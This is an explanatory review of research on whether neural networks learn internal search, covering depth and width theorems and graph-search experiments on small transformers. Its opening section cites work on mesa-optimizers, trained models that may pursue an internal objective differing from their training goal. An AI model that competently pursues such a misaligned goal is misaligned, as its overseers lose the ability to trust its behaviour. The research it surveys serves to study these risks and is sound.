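# Does Scale Produce Learned Search? Experiments on Depth, Width, Recurrence and Training Compute

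## Learned search and the quantities the experiments vary

Learned search is search that a neural network acquires through training, without anyone programming the procedure. Chess programs have long contained hand-written search code, which lists the possible moves, follows each some way ahead and compares the results. A neural network starts with no such code. It is a long series of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which begin at random values. A training algorithm shifts them, example by example, towards values that give better answers. Researchers have trained networks on mazes, graphs and box-pushing puzzles, where good answers seem to require looking ahead, and tested whether anything like a search procedure forms inside them. They also vary the size of the network, the number of passes it makes over a problem and the length of training, to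 find out whether search appears more readily as these increase.

Much of the interest in learned search comes from AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Learned search concerns them because this internal objective may differ from the training objective, and the model could then competently pursue the wrong goal in situations that training never covered.

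### Plans, search and heuristics

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguished between representing a plan and searching, and most of the later argument depends on this distinction. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. The paper defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network represents a plan causally if a simple statistical model can predict the network's future actions from its internal activity, and if editing that activity changes the actions to match. A network searches if it also generates several possible plans, complete or partial, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value.

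A network can therefore have a plan without having searched for it. Taufeeque and colleagues found a causal plan in their Sokoban network that predicted box movements about 50 steps ahead. They found no mechanism for scoring rival plans against each other and concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. A year later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced a mechanism in the same network by which the stronger of two competing routes suppresses the weaker, and they now called the network a mesa-optimizer.

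Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. A network that holds a single plan and keeps repairing it arguably passes that test, but it would fail the 2024 test for search, which requires competing plans to choose from and is closer to what Hubinger and colleagues had in mind.

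A heuristic is a rule that gives the right answer on many inputs without exploring alternatives. For example, "at every junction, take the corridor that points towards the exit" works well in some mazes. In *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues (2023) set out to look for search in small maze-solving networks, and placed some of their candidate mechanisms on a continuum between search and heuristics. They expected that any search a network learned would itself rely on heuristics. They also warned that a sophisticated internal search may be hard to distinguish from a crude heuristic that works well enough. Correct answers alone are therefore weak evidence of search, so many of the experiments either look inside the network or test it on problems designed so that the likely shortcuts fail.

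### A worked example

A directed graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by arrows, called edges, that lead one way only. Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, illustrate their task with a graph that doubles as a small logic problem. It has five edges:

- mammal → warm-blooded
- warm-blooded → can shiver
- mammal → has fur
- has fur → sheds
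- bird → warm-blooded

Each edge stands for a rule such as "if Alice is a mammal, Alice is warm-blooded". The start is "mammal" and the goal is "can shiver". The network must output only the next vertex on a path from start to goal, so it picks between "warm-blooded" and "has fur".

In a hop-by-hop search, one hop from "mammal" leads to "warm-blooded" and "has fur". Neither is the goal, so one hop is not enough to identify the right first move. A second hop extends both partial plans, from "warm-blooded" to "can shiver" and from "has fur" to "sheds". The goal is "can shiver", so the right first move is "warm-blooded".

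The number of steps that such a search must explore is the lookahead. Saparov and colleagues define it as

L = min{ |P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ| }

where P is the path from start to goal, the Sᵢ are the other paths out of the start that share no further vertex with P, and the bars denote length. The formula takes the smaller of two numbers because there are two ways to settle the first move. A searcher can reach the goal, or it can follow every other branch to its end and rule it out. Here both take two steps, so the lookahead is 2. Without the edge from "has fur" to "sheds" it would be 1, since a single step would expose "has fur" as a dead end.

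A rule that ignores the goal and moves to whichever neighbour has the most edges gets the right answer without any search, because "warm-blooded" has three edges and "has fur" has two. Adding the edges "cat → has fur" and "dog → has fur" would give "has fur" four edges. The rule would then choose wrongly, while the hop-by-hop search would proceed as before.

Networks do learn rules of this sort. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained small networks to report which vertices of a random graph have a path between them. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs from the same generator, but they got almost none of the graphs made of two separate chains entirely right. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to a shortcut based on edge counts, which treats two vertices with many edges as likely to have a path between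 them.

Saparov and colleagues tried to remove such shortcuts from their training data. In graphs generated by their basic method, the start was always the only vertex with no incoming edge, and every other vertex had exactly one. A network could have exploited that regularity, so they added more vertices and edges at random, in a way that gives a few vertices many connections.

### Layers, loops and ticks

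Most of the networks are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer breaks its input into tokens (in the graph task, the names of vertices in a list of edges) and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. A layer updates all the vectors at once. Its central operation, attention, computes how relevant every other token is to a given token and adds a mix of their contents, weighted by relevance, to that token's vector. In most designs, the layer then performs a further small calculation on each vector.

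The number of layers matters because a layer can only build on what earlier layers have already computed. In the Alice graph, one layer might bring the information "leads to can shiver" into the vector for "warm-blooded", and only a later layer can then pass it on to "mammal". (Trained transformers can join whole stretches of path in one layer, so their reach may grow much faster than one hop per layer.)

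Convolutional networks suit mazes and board games. They keep a vector for every square of a grid and update it from a small surrounding patch, often three squares by three, using the same weights everywhere. With a patch of that size, information travels one square per layer. Recurrent networks carry an internal state from one step to the next and process it with the same weights each time, which lets them continue a computation over several steps.

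Depth is the number of layers applied one after another in a single pass, and width is the size of the vector that each layer works on. Doubling the depth doubles the number of parameters, while doubling the width roughly quadruples it, because a layer consists mostly of square tables of weights whose sides grow with the width. For example, the 44-layer transformers in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) have 4.92 million parameters at width 96 and 19.6 million at width 192, not counting those that encode the tokens.

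In an ordinary, or untied, network, every layer has its own weights. A looped network applies one block of layers several times, feeding the block's output back in as its input. Its effective depth is the number of layers in the block multiplied by the number of repetitions, so a block of 4 layers repeated 8 times has an effective depth of 32 with the weights of only 4 layers. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained this network and an untied 32-layer network of the same width. The looped network had 3.22 million parameters and the untied one had 25.72 million.

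When a network plays a game, each internal repetition before a move is called a tick. The Sokoban network of 2024 is convolutional and recurrent, with 3 layers and 1.29 million parameters. It runs its layers for 3 ticks, so each move comes after 3 × 3 = 9 layers of sequential computation. Experimenters can also force it to take thinking steps by showing it the same position again and discarding the action it outputs. Six thinking steps at the start of a level add 54 layer applications before the first real move.

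### Controlled sweeps and matched networks

A controlled sweep varies one quantity and holds the others fixed. Saparov and colleagues ran one sweep that increased graph size with the transformer fixed at 8 layers and width 16, and another that increased width with the graphs fixed at a maximum of 31 vertices. Each setting needs several runs because training starts from random weights, determined by a number called the seed, and the same recipe can succeed with one seed and fail with another. They therefore used 14 seeds for each graph size and recorded the share that reached 99.5% accuracy on the training problems. They also set test problems aside before training and deleted any exact copies from the training data, so that a network could not score well by memory alone. Held-out problems may still closely resemble the training problems. Tests of extrapolation use problems larger or harder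 than any in training, where a heuristic is more likely to fail.

Comparing two designs with every other setting held fixed can be misleading. Sesodia and colleagues trained networks to follow arrows around a ring of 16 vertices. At a learning rate of 0.001 (the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights), the looped network solved the task from all five seeds, and the untied network of equal effective depth solved it from none. At 0.0003, the looped network again succeeded from all five seeds, and the untied network succeeded from four. Testing only the first rate would have made the difference between the two designs look much larger.

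Comparing looped with untied networks is also difficult because no untied network matches a looped one in every respect. The table uses a 4-layer network run once as its unit and counts only the weights inside the layers.

| Network | Parameters | Effective depth | Arithmetic per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, run once | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 layers, run 8 times | 1 | 32 | 8 |
| 32 untied layers, same width | 8 | 32 | 8 |
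| 32 untied layers, about 35% of the width | 1 | 32 | 1 |

The measured benefit of looping can depend on which baseline the looped network is compared with. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to add up to 32 three-digit numbers. On the longest sums, a single layer run once got 0.0% right, the same layer looped 12 times got 99.6%, and a network of 12 layers with untied weights got 100%. Looping therefore raised accuracy by 99.6 percentage points over the network with the same number of parameters, but left it 0.4 points below the network with the same effective depth, which had 12 times as many weights.

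Networks can also be matched on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations spent on training, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations). It depends on how many examples the network sees and how many operations each one takes. With the same training compute, a 4-layer network can train on about eight times as many examples as an untied 32-layer network of equal width. The choice of measure can change which network looks better. When Saparov and colleagues trained transformers to write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing up, the larger ones learned from fewer examples but needed many more FLOPs.

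### Three claims about search and scale

The claim that neural networks can learn to search may mean that some setting of a network's weights would make it search, that training from random weights finds such a setting, or that training finds one more readily in larger networks than in small ones. These claims are about representation, training and scale respectively, and they need different evidence.

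Researchers can study representation, which theorists call expressivity, through proofs and hand-built weights, without training a model. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) explicitly separate it from training. They construct a two-layer transformer that performs depth-first search, then prove that gradient-based training can produce one, given suitably curated examples.

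If a network can be shown to search after training, then suitable weights exist and training can find them, at least in that case. A failure in training is harder to interpret, because the right weights may still exist. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified two-layer transformer can handle paths of up to 3² = 9 steps, and an ordinary one reached the same limit in their experiments. Yet their two-layer transformers failed on chain graphs with no path longer than 9 steps, because training on random graphs had led to the shortcut instead. Adding layers did not fix this. Hubinger and colleagues call the missing property reachability, which means that training can get from the starting weights to the algorithm through more or less steady improvement.

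The claim that larger networks learn search more readily is a comparison, so testing it requires a sweep over network sizes. "More readily" must also be defined in measurable terms, as a larger share of seeds that succeed, fewer training examples, or fewer FLOPs. A larger network can do better on one of these measures and worse on another.

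## What proofs say about depth and search

Theorists who study representation ask how many layers a network needs for some setting of its weights to solve a search problem. A transformer can find a goal 32 steps away with far fewer than 32 layers, because each layer can extend the search from every vertex at the same time.

### The doubling argument

Write R(v, r) for the set of vertices that lie within r steps of v, including v itself. Suppose that after some layer the vector for every vertex v stores R(v, r). In the next layer, v can attend to all the vertices in its set and merge their sets into its own:

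R(v, 2r) = the union of R(u, r) over all u in R(v, r)

The merge finds every node reachable from v in at most 2r steps, because any path of that length has a midpoint within r steps of both ends. The midpoint is in v's set, and the far end is in the midpoint's set. The list of edges gives R(v, 1), so one merge covers 2 steps, two merges cover 4, and a path of length D takes log₂ D merges, rounded up.

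On a chain of vertices numbered 0 to 32, the set for vertex 0 extends to vertex 2 after one merge, then to 4, 8, 16 and 32. The fifth merge can extend the set from 16 to 32 because the set for vertex 16 has grown at the same rate and already reaches 32. Ten merges cover 1,024 steps and 20 cover about a million. Ye and colleagues' simplified transformer triples its reach with each layer, but the depth it needs still grows logarithmically with distance.

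To choose a first move, the network compares the sets of the start's neighbours and picks a neighbour whose set contains the goal. This arguably counts as search, since it weighs every available first move by where the move can lead. The sets contain no routes, though, so the network has to repeat the comparison at each move. (Saparov and colleagues found sets of this kind inside trained transformers.)

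Each set also needs about n bits for a graph with n vertices, so the vectors must grow with the graph. This is feasible for a maze, where each vertex is a square. In Sokoban, a vertex would be a complete arrangement of the player and the boxes, and four boxes on 64 open squares have 635,376 possible arrangements even before counting the player's position. A network with about a million parameters cannot keep a set for each arrangement, so the doubling argument does not carry over directly to Sokoban.

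### Theorems on logarithmic depth

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves results of this kind by comparing a transformer to a cluster of computers. Each computer holds a small part of the input. In each round, the computers compute on what they hold and then exchange messages of limited size. A transformer with R + 1 layers can imitate any R-round procedure if the computers' memories are small enough, and a cluster can imitate an L-layer transformer in a number of rounds proportional to L.

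Known cluster algorithms can therefore be converted into transformers. One of them finds the connected components of an undirected graph, which are the groups of vertices joined by paths. If no two vertices in a component are more than D steps apart, the transformer needs only depth proportional to log D and width that grows as a small power of the input length. The comparison also implies that, if a conjecture about clusters holds, transformers whose width is well below D need depth of at least order log D. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, extended both the upper and lower bounds to a family of tasks equivalent to connectivity.

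The gain depends on attention, which can connect any two tokens within one layer. Sanford and colleagues contrast transformers with graph neural networks, which pass messages only along a graph's edges. At small width, these networks need a depth that grows as a power of the graph's size. Convolutional networks have a similar limit, because information in them typically travels one square per layer.

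Most of these theorems leave the constants open, but Sanford and colleagues give a specific number of layers for one task. In the k-hop task, the network reads a string of letters, goes back from the last letter to its previous occurrence, moves to the letter just after it, and repeats this from each new letter for k hops in total. In "baebcabebdea", one hop from the final "a" leads to "b" and a second leads to "c". A transformer of constant width can make k hops with log₂ k + 2 layers, rounded down. Trained networks closely matched this count: four layers handled up to 4 hops, five handled up to 8, and six handled up to 16, the most tested. This shows that training can find a procedure that doubles the number of hops with each added layer, but it does not show that training produces search, because the task has no branches to choose between.

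Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, built a transformer that decides whether a path exists between two vertices of a directed graph. Its first 17 layers identify which pair of vertices each token represents. A two-layer block then doubles the length of path the transformer can detect. The first layer checks, for every triple of vertices i, k and j, whether i reaches k and k reaches j. The second checks, for each i and j, whether any such k exists. The block repeats with the same weights log₂ n times, rounded up, and one last layer reads off the answer.

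This construction covers every graph of up to 128 vertices with 32 layers, and up to 2.1 billion vertices with 80 layers. For a graph of n vertices, it also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is about two million for 128 vertices and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion.

In the same paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, even if its width, or its supply of blank tokens, grows as any polynomial in the input length n. They assume that numbers have a precision of order log n bits and that a simple procedure can generate the weights for each input length. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve if their gates can test whether at least a given number of inputs are 1. If path-finding lies outside TC⁰, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it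 on graphs of every size. Such a transformer can still be right on every graph up to some size, as the 32-layer example shows, or on most larger graphs.

### The conjectures behind the lower bounds

No one has proved that path-finding lies outside TC⁰. *Path Isolation and Reachability in Surface-Embedded Graphs* (2026) explains that deciding whether a directed path exists captures exactly the class NL, the problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with memory proportional to log n. The undirected version captures L, the problems that a deterministic machine can solve with the same memory. The fixed-depth limit therefore depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ differs from NL, or from L when the graphs are undirected. Even if the conjecture is true, it rules out only constant depth, and a depth that grows with n but more slowly than log n would remain possible.

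The logarithmic lower bounds depend on the "one-versus-two-cycle" conjecture. Under this conjecture, a cluster of machines, each with memory much smaller than the input, needs at least order log N rounds to distinguish a single ring of N vertices from two separate rings of N/2. Every vertex has two neighbours in both cases, so looking at a small neighbourhood isn't enough to tell them apart.

Both conjectures still stood in early December 2026, although AI systems had settled several related questions that autumn. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, listed among OpenAI's October results a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with logarithmic memory. Later that month, Aaronson (2026), in *Podcasts about the Topic: Part II*, noted that an OpenAI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The depth bounds do not assume that hypothesis, though many other hardness results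 do.

In November, William Hoza proved that NL equals UL, a version of NL in which the machine has at most one way to accept an input. *LogCFL = UAuxPDA(O(log n), poly(n))* (Pavan, 2026) extended Hoza's technique to a larger class. Both results show that classes containing L are equal, so they do not settle whether TC⁰ is smaller. Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, also from November, separates two classes, but they are classes of algebraic circuits. According to the blog that published *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes.

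None of these results affects the cycle conjecture. In their review of the field that month, Ma and Sojoudi still described logarithmic depth as necessary for connectivity.

### Depth-first search with one layer and with two

Ma and Sojoudi prove a lower bound that doesn't rely on a conjecture, and they supply computer-checked proofs of their theorems. They study a network that outputs, at each step, the next vertex a depth-first search would visit. Each output is added to the network's input, which therefore records where the search has been, and the network has to compute only one move at a time. This lets a fixed number of layers carry out a search of any length without contradicting the logarithmic bounds, which apply to answers given in a single pass.

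The resource they measure is representation size, which is the number of attention heads in a layer (parallel copies of the attention operation) multiplied by the width and by the number of bits in each stored number. This is the amount of information that one layer of attention can deliver to a single token. They claim no advantage for two layers over one in parameters or running time.

A basic step of depth-first search is to look up a vertex that the current vertex leads to. Ma and Sojoudi proved that a one-layer transformer needs a representation size of at least order N² to do this on dense graphs, which have N vertices and order N² edges. Two layers can carry out the whole search with a representation size of order N log N. For 1,000 vertices, ignoring constants, these sizes are one million and about 10,000.

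The lower bound comes from a communication problem called INDEX. A sender holds a list of M bits. A receiver holds a position in the list and must work out the bit at that position using a single message from the sender. The sender does not know which bit the receiver wants, so the message must carry information about all of them, which takes on the order of M bits.

Ma and Sojoudi turn the list into a graph with one edge per bit. The sender decides where each edge ends, choosing between two vertices that stand for 0 and 1. The receiver decides where each edge begins. The edge at his position starts at a vertex q, and all the others start elsewhere. A network that correctly names the vertex that q leads to has therefore found the receiver's bit. (Laying the edges out in a grid keeps them all distinct with only about 3√M vertices, so M can be of order N².)

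In a one-layer transformer, the token for q receives a weighted sum of contributions from all the tokens. The sender can compute the share that comes from the end vertices, because before the first layer the vector for an end vertex contains no information about where its edge begins. She sends that share, and the receiver adds his own and finishes the calculation. Her message is about as long as the layer's representation size, and it is enough to solve the puzzle, so the representation size must be at least of order M.

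A second layer removes this obstacle. In the two-layer construction, the first layer copies the start of each edge into the vector for its end, so that one token holds the whole edge. In the second layer, one head raises the scores of the vertices that the current vertex leads to and cancels any already in the trace. Another head gives a smaller score to the vertex from which the search first arrived, so the search backtracks only when no unvisited neighbour remains.

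### Looking further ahead with more layers

Plain depth-first search picks its next branch without regard to the goal. Ma and Sojoudi construct a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers that first checks which unvisited neighbours have the goal within 2^(k−3) steps. If any do, it moves to one of them. Otherwise, it makes an ordinary depth-first move. Counting the step to the neighbour, it looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead.

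| Layers (k) | Doublings | Steps checked beyond each neighbour | Total look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| 7 | 4 | 16 | 17 |
| 8 | 5 | 32 | 33 |

Three layers are overhead. One assembles the edges, one collects each vertex's immediate neighbours, and the last chooses the move. Each layer in between doubles how far the search reaches from each vertex. In this design every token can attend to every other, whereas in most language models a token can attend only to earlier ones.

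The check is a yes-or-no test, so the network may choose a neighbour that is not on the shortest path. It also identifies the right branch only when the goal is within range. Suppose the goal is 40 steps away and every other branch ends after 3. The lookahead in Saparov and colleagues' sense is only 3, because searching 3 steps is enough to rule out the other branches, but the 8-layer construction cannot rule them out this way and would fall back on an ordinary depth-first move. The table shows what some setting of the weights can achieve, but nobody has proved that k layers cannot look further.

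### What the learning theorem assumes

Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training by gradient flow can produce the two-layer search. Gradient flow is an idealised form of training in which the weights move downhill on the training loss continuously rather than in separate steps.

All the training graphs have the same shape, a chain of three edges leading to a hub with K dead ends. The target is unreachable, so a depth-first search has to try each dead end, return to the hub after each one, and then backtrack along the chain. The network trains on 2K + 2 of these moves, averaged over every relabelling of the vertices.

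The averaging makes the mathematics tractable because it treats all vertices alike. If each of the four trainable N × N tables of weights starts with one value along the diagonal and one value everywhere else, it keeps that form during training, so the proof has to follow only eight numbers. Ma and Sojoudi show that the loss falls towards zero on every directed graph with N vertices, at every point of every valid search, even though the network trained on only one shape. In numerical runs with 16 vertices, the loss fell at the predicted rates on 64,325 search positions drawn from 300 random graphs.

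However, much of the algorithm is in place before training starts. The first layer, which assembles the edges, is built by hand and never changes. The parts of the second layer that determine what each head writes are also fixed by hand. Training adjusts only which tokens the heads attend to, starting from small values in a particular arrangement. If all the values start out equal instead, the head responsible for backtracking can stay inactive forever, depending on the convention used for derivatives at zero. The theorem does not cover random starting weights in every layer, finite training steps or less orderly data, all of which are features of ordinary training.

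The training examples also show depth-first search move by move, so the theorem is about learning to imitate a supplied search procedure. A network trained only on correct answers, or on a reward for winning, would have to discover the procedure without demonstrations.

The theorem also does not show that deeper networks learn search more easily. It applies to two layers, and the networks in the table are built by hand. Extra layers let a network represent more procedures, but they also add weights that training must coordinate, and the proofs do not show which effect is stronger. Sanford and colleagues likewise left open the theoretical question of how transformers learn their logarithmic-depth solutions.

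### Predictions for the experiments

For transformers that answer in a single pass, the theorems predict a depth threshold that rises by a fixed number of layers each time the lookahead doubles. The exact threshold is less certain. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction would use 28 layers for a graph of 32 vertices, while Ma and Sojoudi's uses 8 layers for a lookahead of 33 steps, and trained networks may need fewer layers than either. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction repeats its doubling block with the same weights, so looped networks should be able to represent the procedure as well as networks with separate weights for each layer.

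Extra width should help until the vectors can hold the sets of reachable vertices, and much less after that. Merrill and Sabharwal tested depth against width on a related task, in which a network reads a series of reorderings of five objects and must report their combined effect after each one. From a fitted line, they estimated that networks of width 512 could track at most about 23 reorderings with 6 layers and about 310 with 24. With 6 layers, increasing the width eightfold, from 128 to 1,024, raised the maximum only from about 9 to about 30. They kept the best of several seeds at each size, so these numbers describe the best training runs rather than typical ones. Unlike search, the task involves no choice between branches.

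The lower bounds on depth also no longer apply when the width reaches the length of the input. They assume that a network can perform any calculation within a single vector, so one wide enough token could gather the whole input and solve the problem, as Sanford and colleagues point out. Many experiments use graphs with only a few dozen edges, and a wide, shallow network that solved those would not contradict any of the theorems.

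A narrow network below the threshold that still scores well is probably relying on a heuristic. If a network well above the threshold fails despite being wide enough to hold the sets, training probably failed to find suitable weights, since such weights exist. The theorems do not show how often training will fail in this way, or whether adding layers makes such failures rarer.

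## Transformers trained to search graphs given in the prompt

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* bears directly on these predictions. Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers from random weights to find paths through graphs, identified the mechanism the models had learned, and then varied the sizes of the graphs and networks. Training produced a search procedure on small graphs, but most runs failed on larger graphs, and larger networks learned no more easily.

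As in the Alice example, the network must name the next vertex on a path from start to goal, and it answers in a single pass. The graphs have no cycles, and their edges are listed in random order. If there are several paths, the next vertex on any of them is correct.

### Three ways to generate the graphs

The naive method arranges the vertices in a line and draws edges from left to right at random, so no cycle can form. Each vertex gets one incoming edge with probability 5/8, and two, three or four with probability 1/8 each. The start and goal are a random pair of connected vertices. The lookahead in these graphs is usually 1 or 2. Larger values are exponentially rarer, and values above 6 almost never occur in graphs of 41 vertices. A network can therefore get nearly every training problem right by searching only a few steps ahead.

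The star method puts the start vertex at the centre and runs several chains of equal length outwards from it, with the goal at the end of one. It produces long lookaheads, but every vertex except the start has exactly one incoming edge, so a network can trace the path back from the goal without choosing between edges.

The balanced method also begins with a star. It picks a lookahead L uniformly at random, builds a chain of L edges from start to goal, and adds competing chains of L or L + 1 edges, so that a shallower search cannot rule any of them out. It may also add a chain leading into the start, which makes the start vertex harder to identify. Extra vertices are then attached at random, with up to three edges in each direction. They connect more often to vertices that already have many edges, so a vertex's number of edges has little relation to whether it is on the path. This removes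 the shortcuts that Saparov and colleagues had identified, although no generator can guarantee that it leaves no others.

### Accuracy on small graphs

The main networks had 6 layers, a width of 16 and one attention head per layer, and every token could attend to every other. Each trained on 883 million examples with graphs of up to 41 vertices. The table shows accuracy on new problems, first for naive graphs and then for balanced graphs at several lookaheads.

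| Training data | Naive graphs | L = 4 | L = 5 | L = 12 | L = 14 | L = 16 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Star | 0.65 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Balanced, L up to 20 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Balanced, L up to 12 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

At a lookahead of 20, there are only enough vertices for two branches, so an accuracy of 0.49 is no better than chance. The network trained on the naive data evidently learned a shallow method. It did well up to a lookahead of 4, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 5, even though its training data included some problems with that lookahead.

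The star data worked surprisingly well on balanced graphs, perhaps because each of them still has a star at its core. On naive graphs, which have no such core, the same network scored only 0.65. (Language models that must write out a whole branch of a star graph fail at the task. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, traces this to an excess of supervision.)

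The network trained on the full range of balanced graphs scored at least 0.96 at every lookahead. It also scored 0.99 on naive graphs, which come from a different generator, and this suggests it had learned more than a quirk of its training data. But performance stayed high only slightly beyond the lookaheads used in training. The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 still did well at 13 and 14, then fell to 0.84 at 15 and 0.67 at 16.

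### The path-merging mechanism

Saparov and colleagues suspected that these networks merge sets of reachable vertices, as in the doubling argument. They call this path-merging. To test for it, they developed a method that reconstructs a network's computation on one input at a time.

The method starts with attention weights, which control how much one token's vector takes from another's. It sets each weight in the last layer to zero or to a large value, and counts the weight as important if the score of the network's chosen answer drops. It then repeats the test in earlier layers, where a weight also counts as important if changing it disturbs an important weight in the last layer.

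The method next tests what each important weight depends on. It replaces a vertex's name in the input with an unused one, or deletes the code for a token's position, and measures whether the two tokens still match as strongly. Finally, it works up from the input, keeping an attention operation only if earlier operations have supplied the information it depends on and its result reaches the output.

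An input counts as explained by path-merging if each vertex on the correct path has an unbroken chain of merges leading to the final token in the last layer. In the network trained on lookaheads up to 20, path-merging explained 92% to 99% of inputs at each lookahead from 1 to 19. In a network with random weights, it explained 5% of inputs at a lookahead of 1 and none beyond that.

These percentages do not show that the chains determine the answer. In the network trained on naive graphs, the method found complete chains for 88% of inputs with a lookahead of 5, but the network answered only 26% of such problems correctly, so the chains can evidently be present when the answer is wrong.

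The distances over which the networks copy information are more convincing evidence. On 100 problems with a lookahead of 9, the network trained on the full range worked backwards from the goal, so each vertex collected the vertices that lead to it. A vertex on the path copied mostly from the vertex one step before it in the first two layers, two steps before it in the third, and four steps before it in the fourth. These are the distances the doubling argument predicts if the first layer only assembles the edges.

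At that rate, 6 layers could cover 32 steps, more than the 20 that this network needed. The 6-layer network that Ma and Sojoudi built by hand looks only 9 steps ahead, so the trained network uses its depth more efficiently. A second network, trained on lookaheads up to 12, worked mainly backwards in its first and fourth layers and mainly forwards in its second and third. Saparov and colleagues suggest that the direction may depend on the random seed.

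They also checked whether each merge was maximal, meaning that it joined the largest sets available at that layer. Suppose the vector for vertex 1 holds the set {1, 2}. Merging it with the set {2, 3} from vertex 2 adds vertex 3, while merging it with the earlier set {2} adds nothing. Depending on the lookahead, 69% to 86% of merges were maximal in the network trained on the full range of lookaheads, and 65% to 80% were maximal in the network trained on lookaheads up to 12.

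This may explain why that second network extrapolated so little. Four maximal merges cover 16 steps, so a network that always merged the largest sets would have solved problems with a lookahead of 16 without training on them. But training on lookaheads up to 12 only requires the sets to grow from 8 steps to 12, and the network has more layers than it needs, so incomplete merges do not reduce its accuracy in training. The gradual fall in accuracy between lookaheads of 13 and 17 fits this explanation, but Saparov and colleagues did not test it directly, for example by removing the spare layers.

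### Larger graphs

To measure how difficulty grows with graph size, Saparov and colleagues kept the network at 8 layers and width 16, raised the maximum graph size in steps from 9 to 49 vertices, and trained each seed on 236 million balanced examples. As the graphs grew, the share of the 14 seeds that succeeded fell towards zero, and the lowest test loss among the seeds rose faster and faster.

Insufficient depth probably does not explain this. A graph of 49 vertices allows a lookahead of at most 24, and a network with only 6 layers had already handled 20. The edge-count shortcut that Ye and colleagues describe does not seem to apply either. They proved that their simplified transformers learn it when too many training graphs contain paths longer than the layers can cover. Both simplified and ordinary transformers learned the exact algorithm when trained only on graphs whose paths the layers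 could cover. In the simplified design, 8 layers cover 3⁸ = 6,561 steps, far more than any of these graphs requires. Suitable weights therefore very likely existed, and training failed to find them.

Some of the failed seeds might have succeeded with larger batches or with more training than the limit allowed. The successful 41-vertex network was trained on nearly four times as many examples as the networks in the sweep. It received roughly 860,000 weight updates, against 920,000 in the sweep, but each was averaged over 1,024 examples rather than 256, which gives a less noisy estimate of the gradient.

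### Larger networks

The conclusion about scale rests mainly on a second sweep, which used graphs of up to 31 vertices and networks of 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters, not counting those that encode the tokens. Each size had four seeds. The loss first fell to a plateau near 1, about what a network would get by guessing among two or three candidates. By then the networks had probably learned to output a neighbour of the start, but not to pick the right one. The loss dropped again later, when a network found the solution.

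Larger networks reached the plateau sooner, but the training needed to reach the solution had no visible relation to network size. Extra parameters therefore seem to have sped up learning of the easy part of the task but not the search part.

Two further experiments made it less likely that this result came from the main networks' unusual design. Those networks store a token's identity and position in separate entries of each vector, and they let tokens attend in both directions. Saparov and colleagues repeated both sweeps with networks closer to today's language models, in which tokens attend only to earlier ones and rotary embeddings encode position by rotating the vectors that attention compares. These networks had 2.2 million to 60.4 million parameters, with two seeds per setting. They also struggled on larger graphs, and making the networks larger did not help.

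In the other experiment, each edge was a sentence such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and the task was to find the next step of a proof. The graphs had up to 30 vertices. Training again became harder as the graphs grew, particularly when difficulty was measured in FLOPs. These networks also started from random weights, so the experiment tested a different input format, not the abilities of a pretrained language model.

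### Writing the search out

Saparov and colleagues also tested two versions of the task in which the network writes out its search step by step, similar to chain-of-thought, in which language models write out their reasoning before answering.

In the depth-first version, the network continues a list of visited vertices, and any valid next move counts as correct. Networks with 3 layers learned the training data at every graph size tested, up to 47 vertices, although larger graphs took more training. Their success at every size agrees with the later proof by Ma and Sojoudi that a fixed number of layers is enough.

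The size sweep for this task used graphs of up to 35 vertices, networks of 0.4 million to 47.2 million parameters and 15 seeds per size. Larger networks learned from fewer examples but needed many more FLOPs. Scale would therefore help someone with limited data and plenty of computing power, but it did not help by the measure that Saparov and colleagues emphasise, total training compute.

The training data again mattered a great deal. A 7-layer network with standard training often failed when the search had to backtrack far. Its accuracy fell from 1.00 at a backtracking distance of 0 to 0.46 at 3 and 0.15 at 15. Inserting blank tokens at random between the visited vertices raised accuracy at distance 15 to 0.87, but did not make larger graphs easier to learn.

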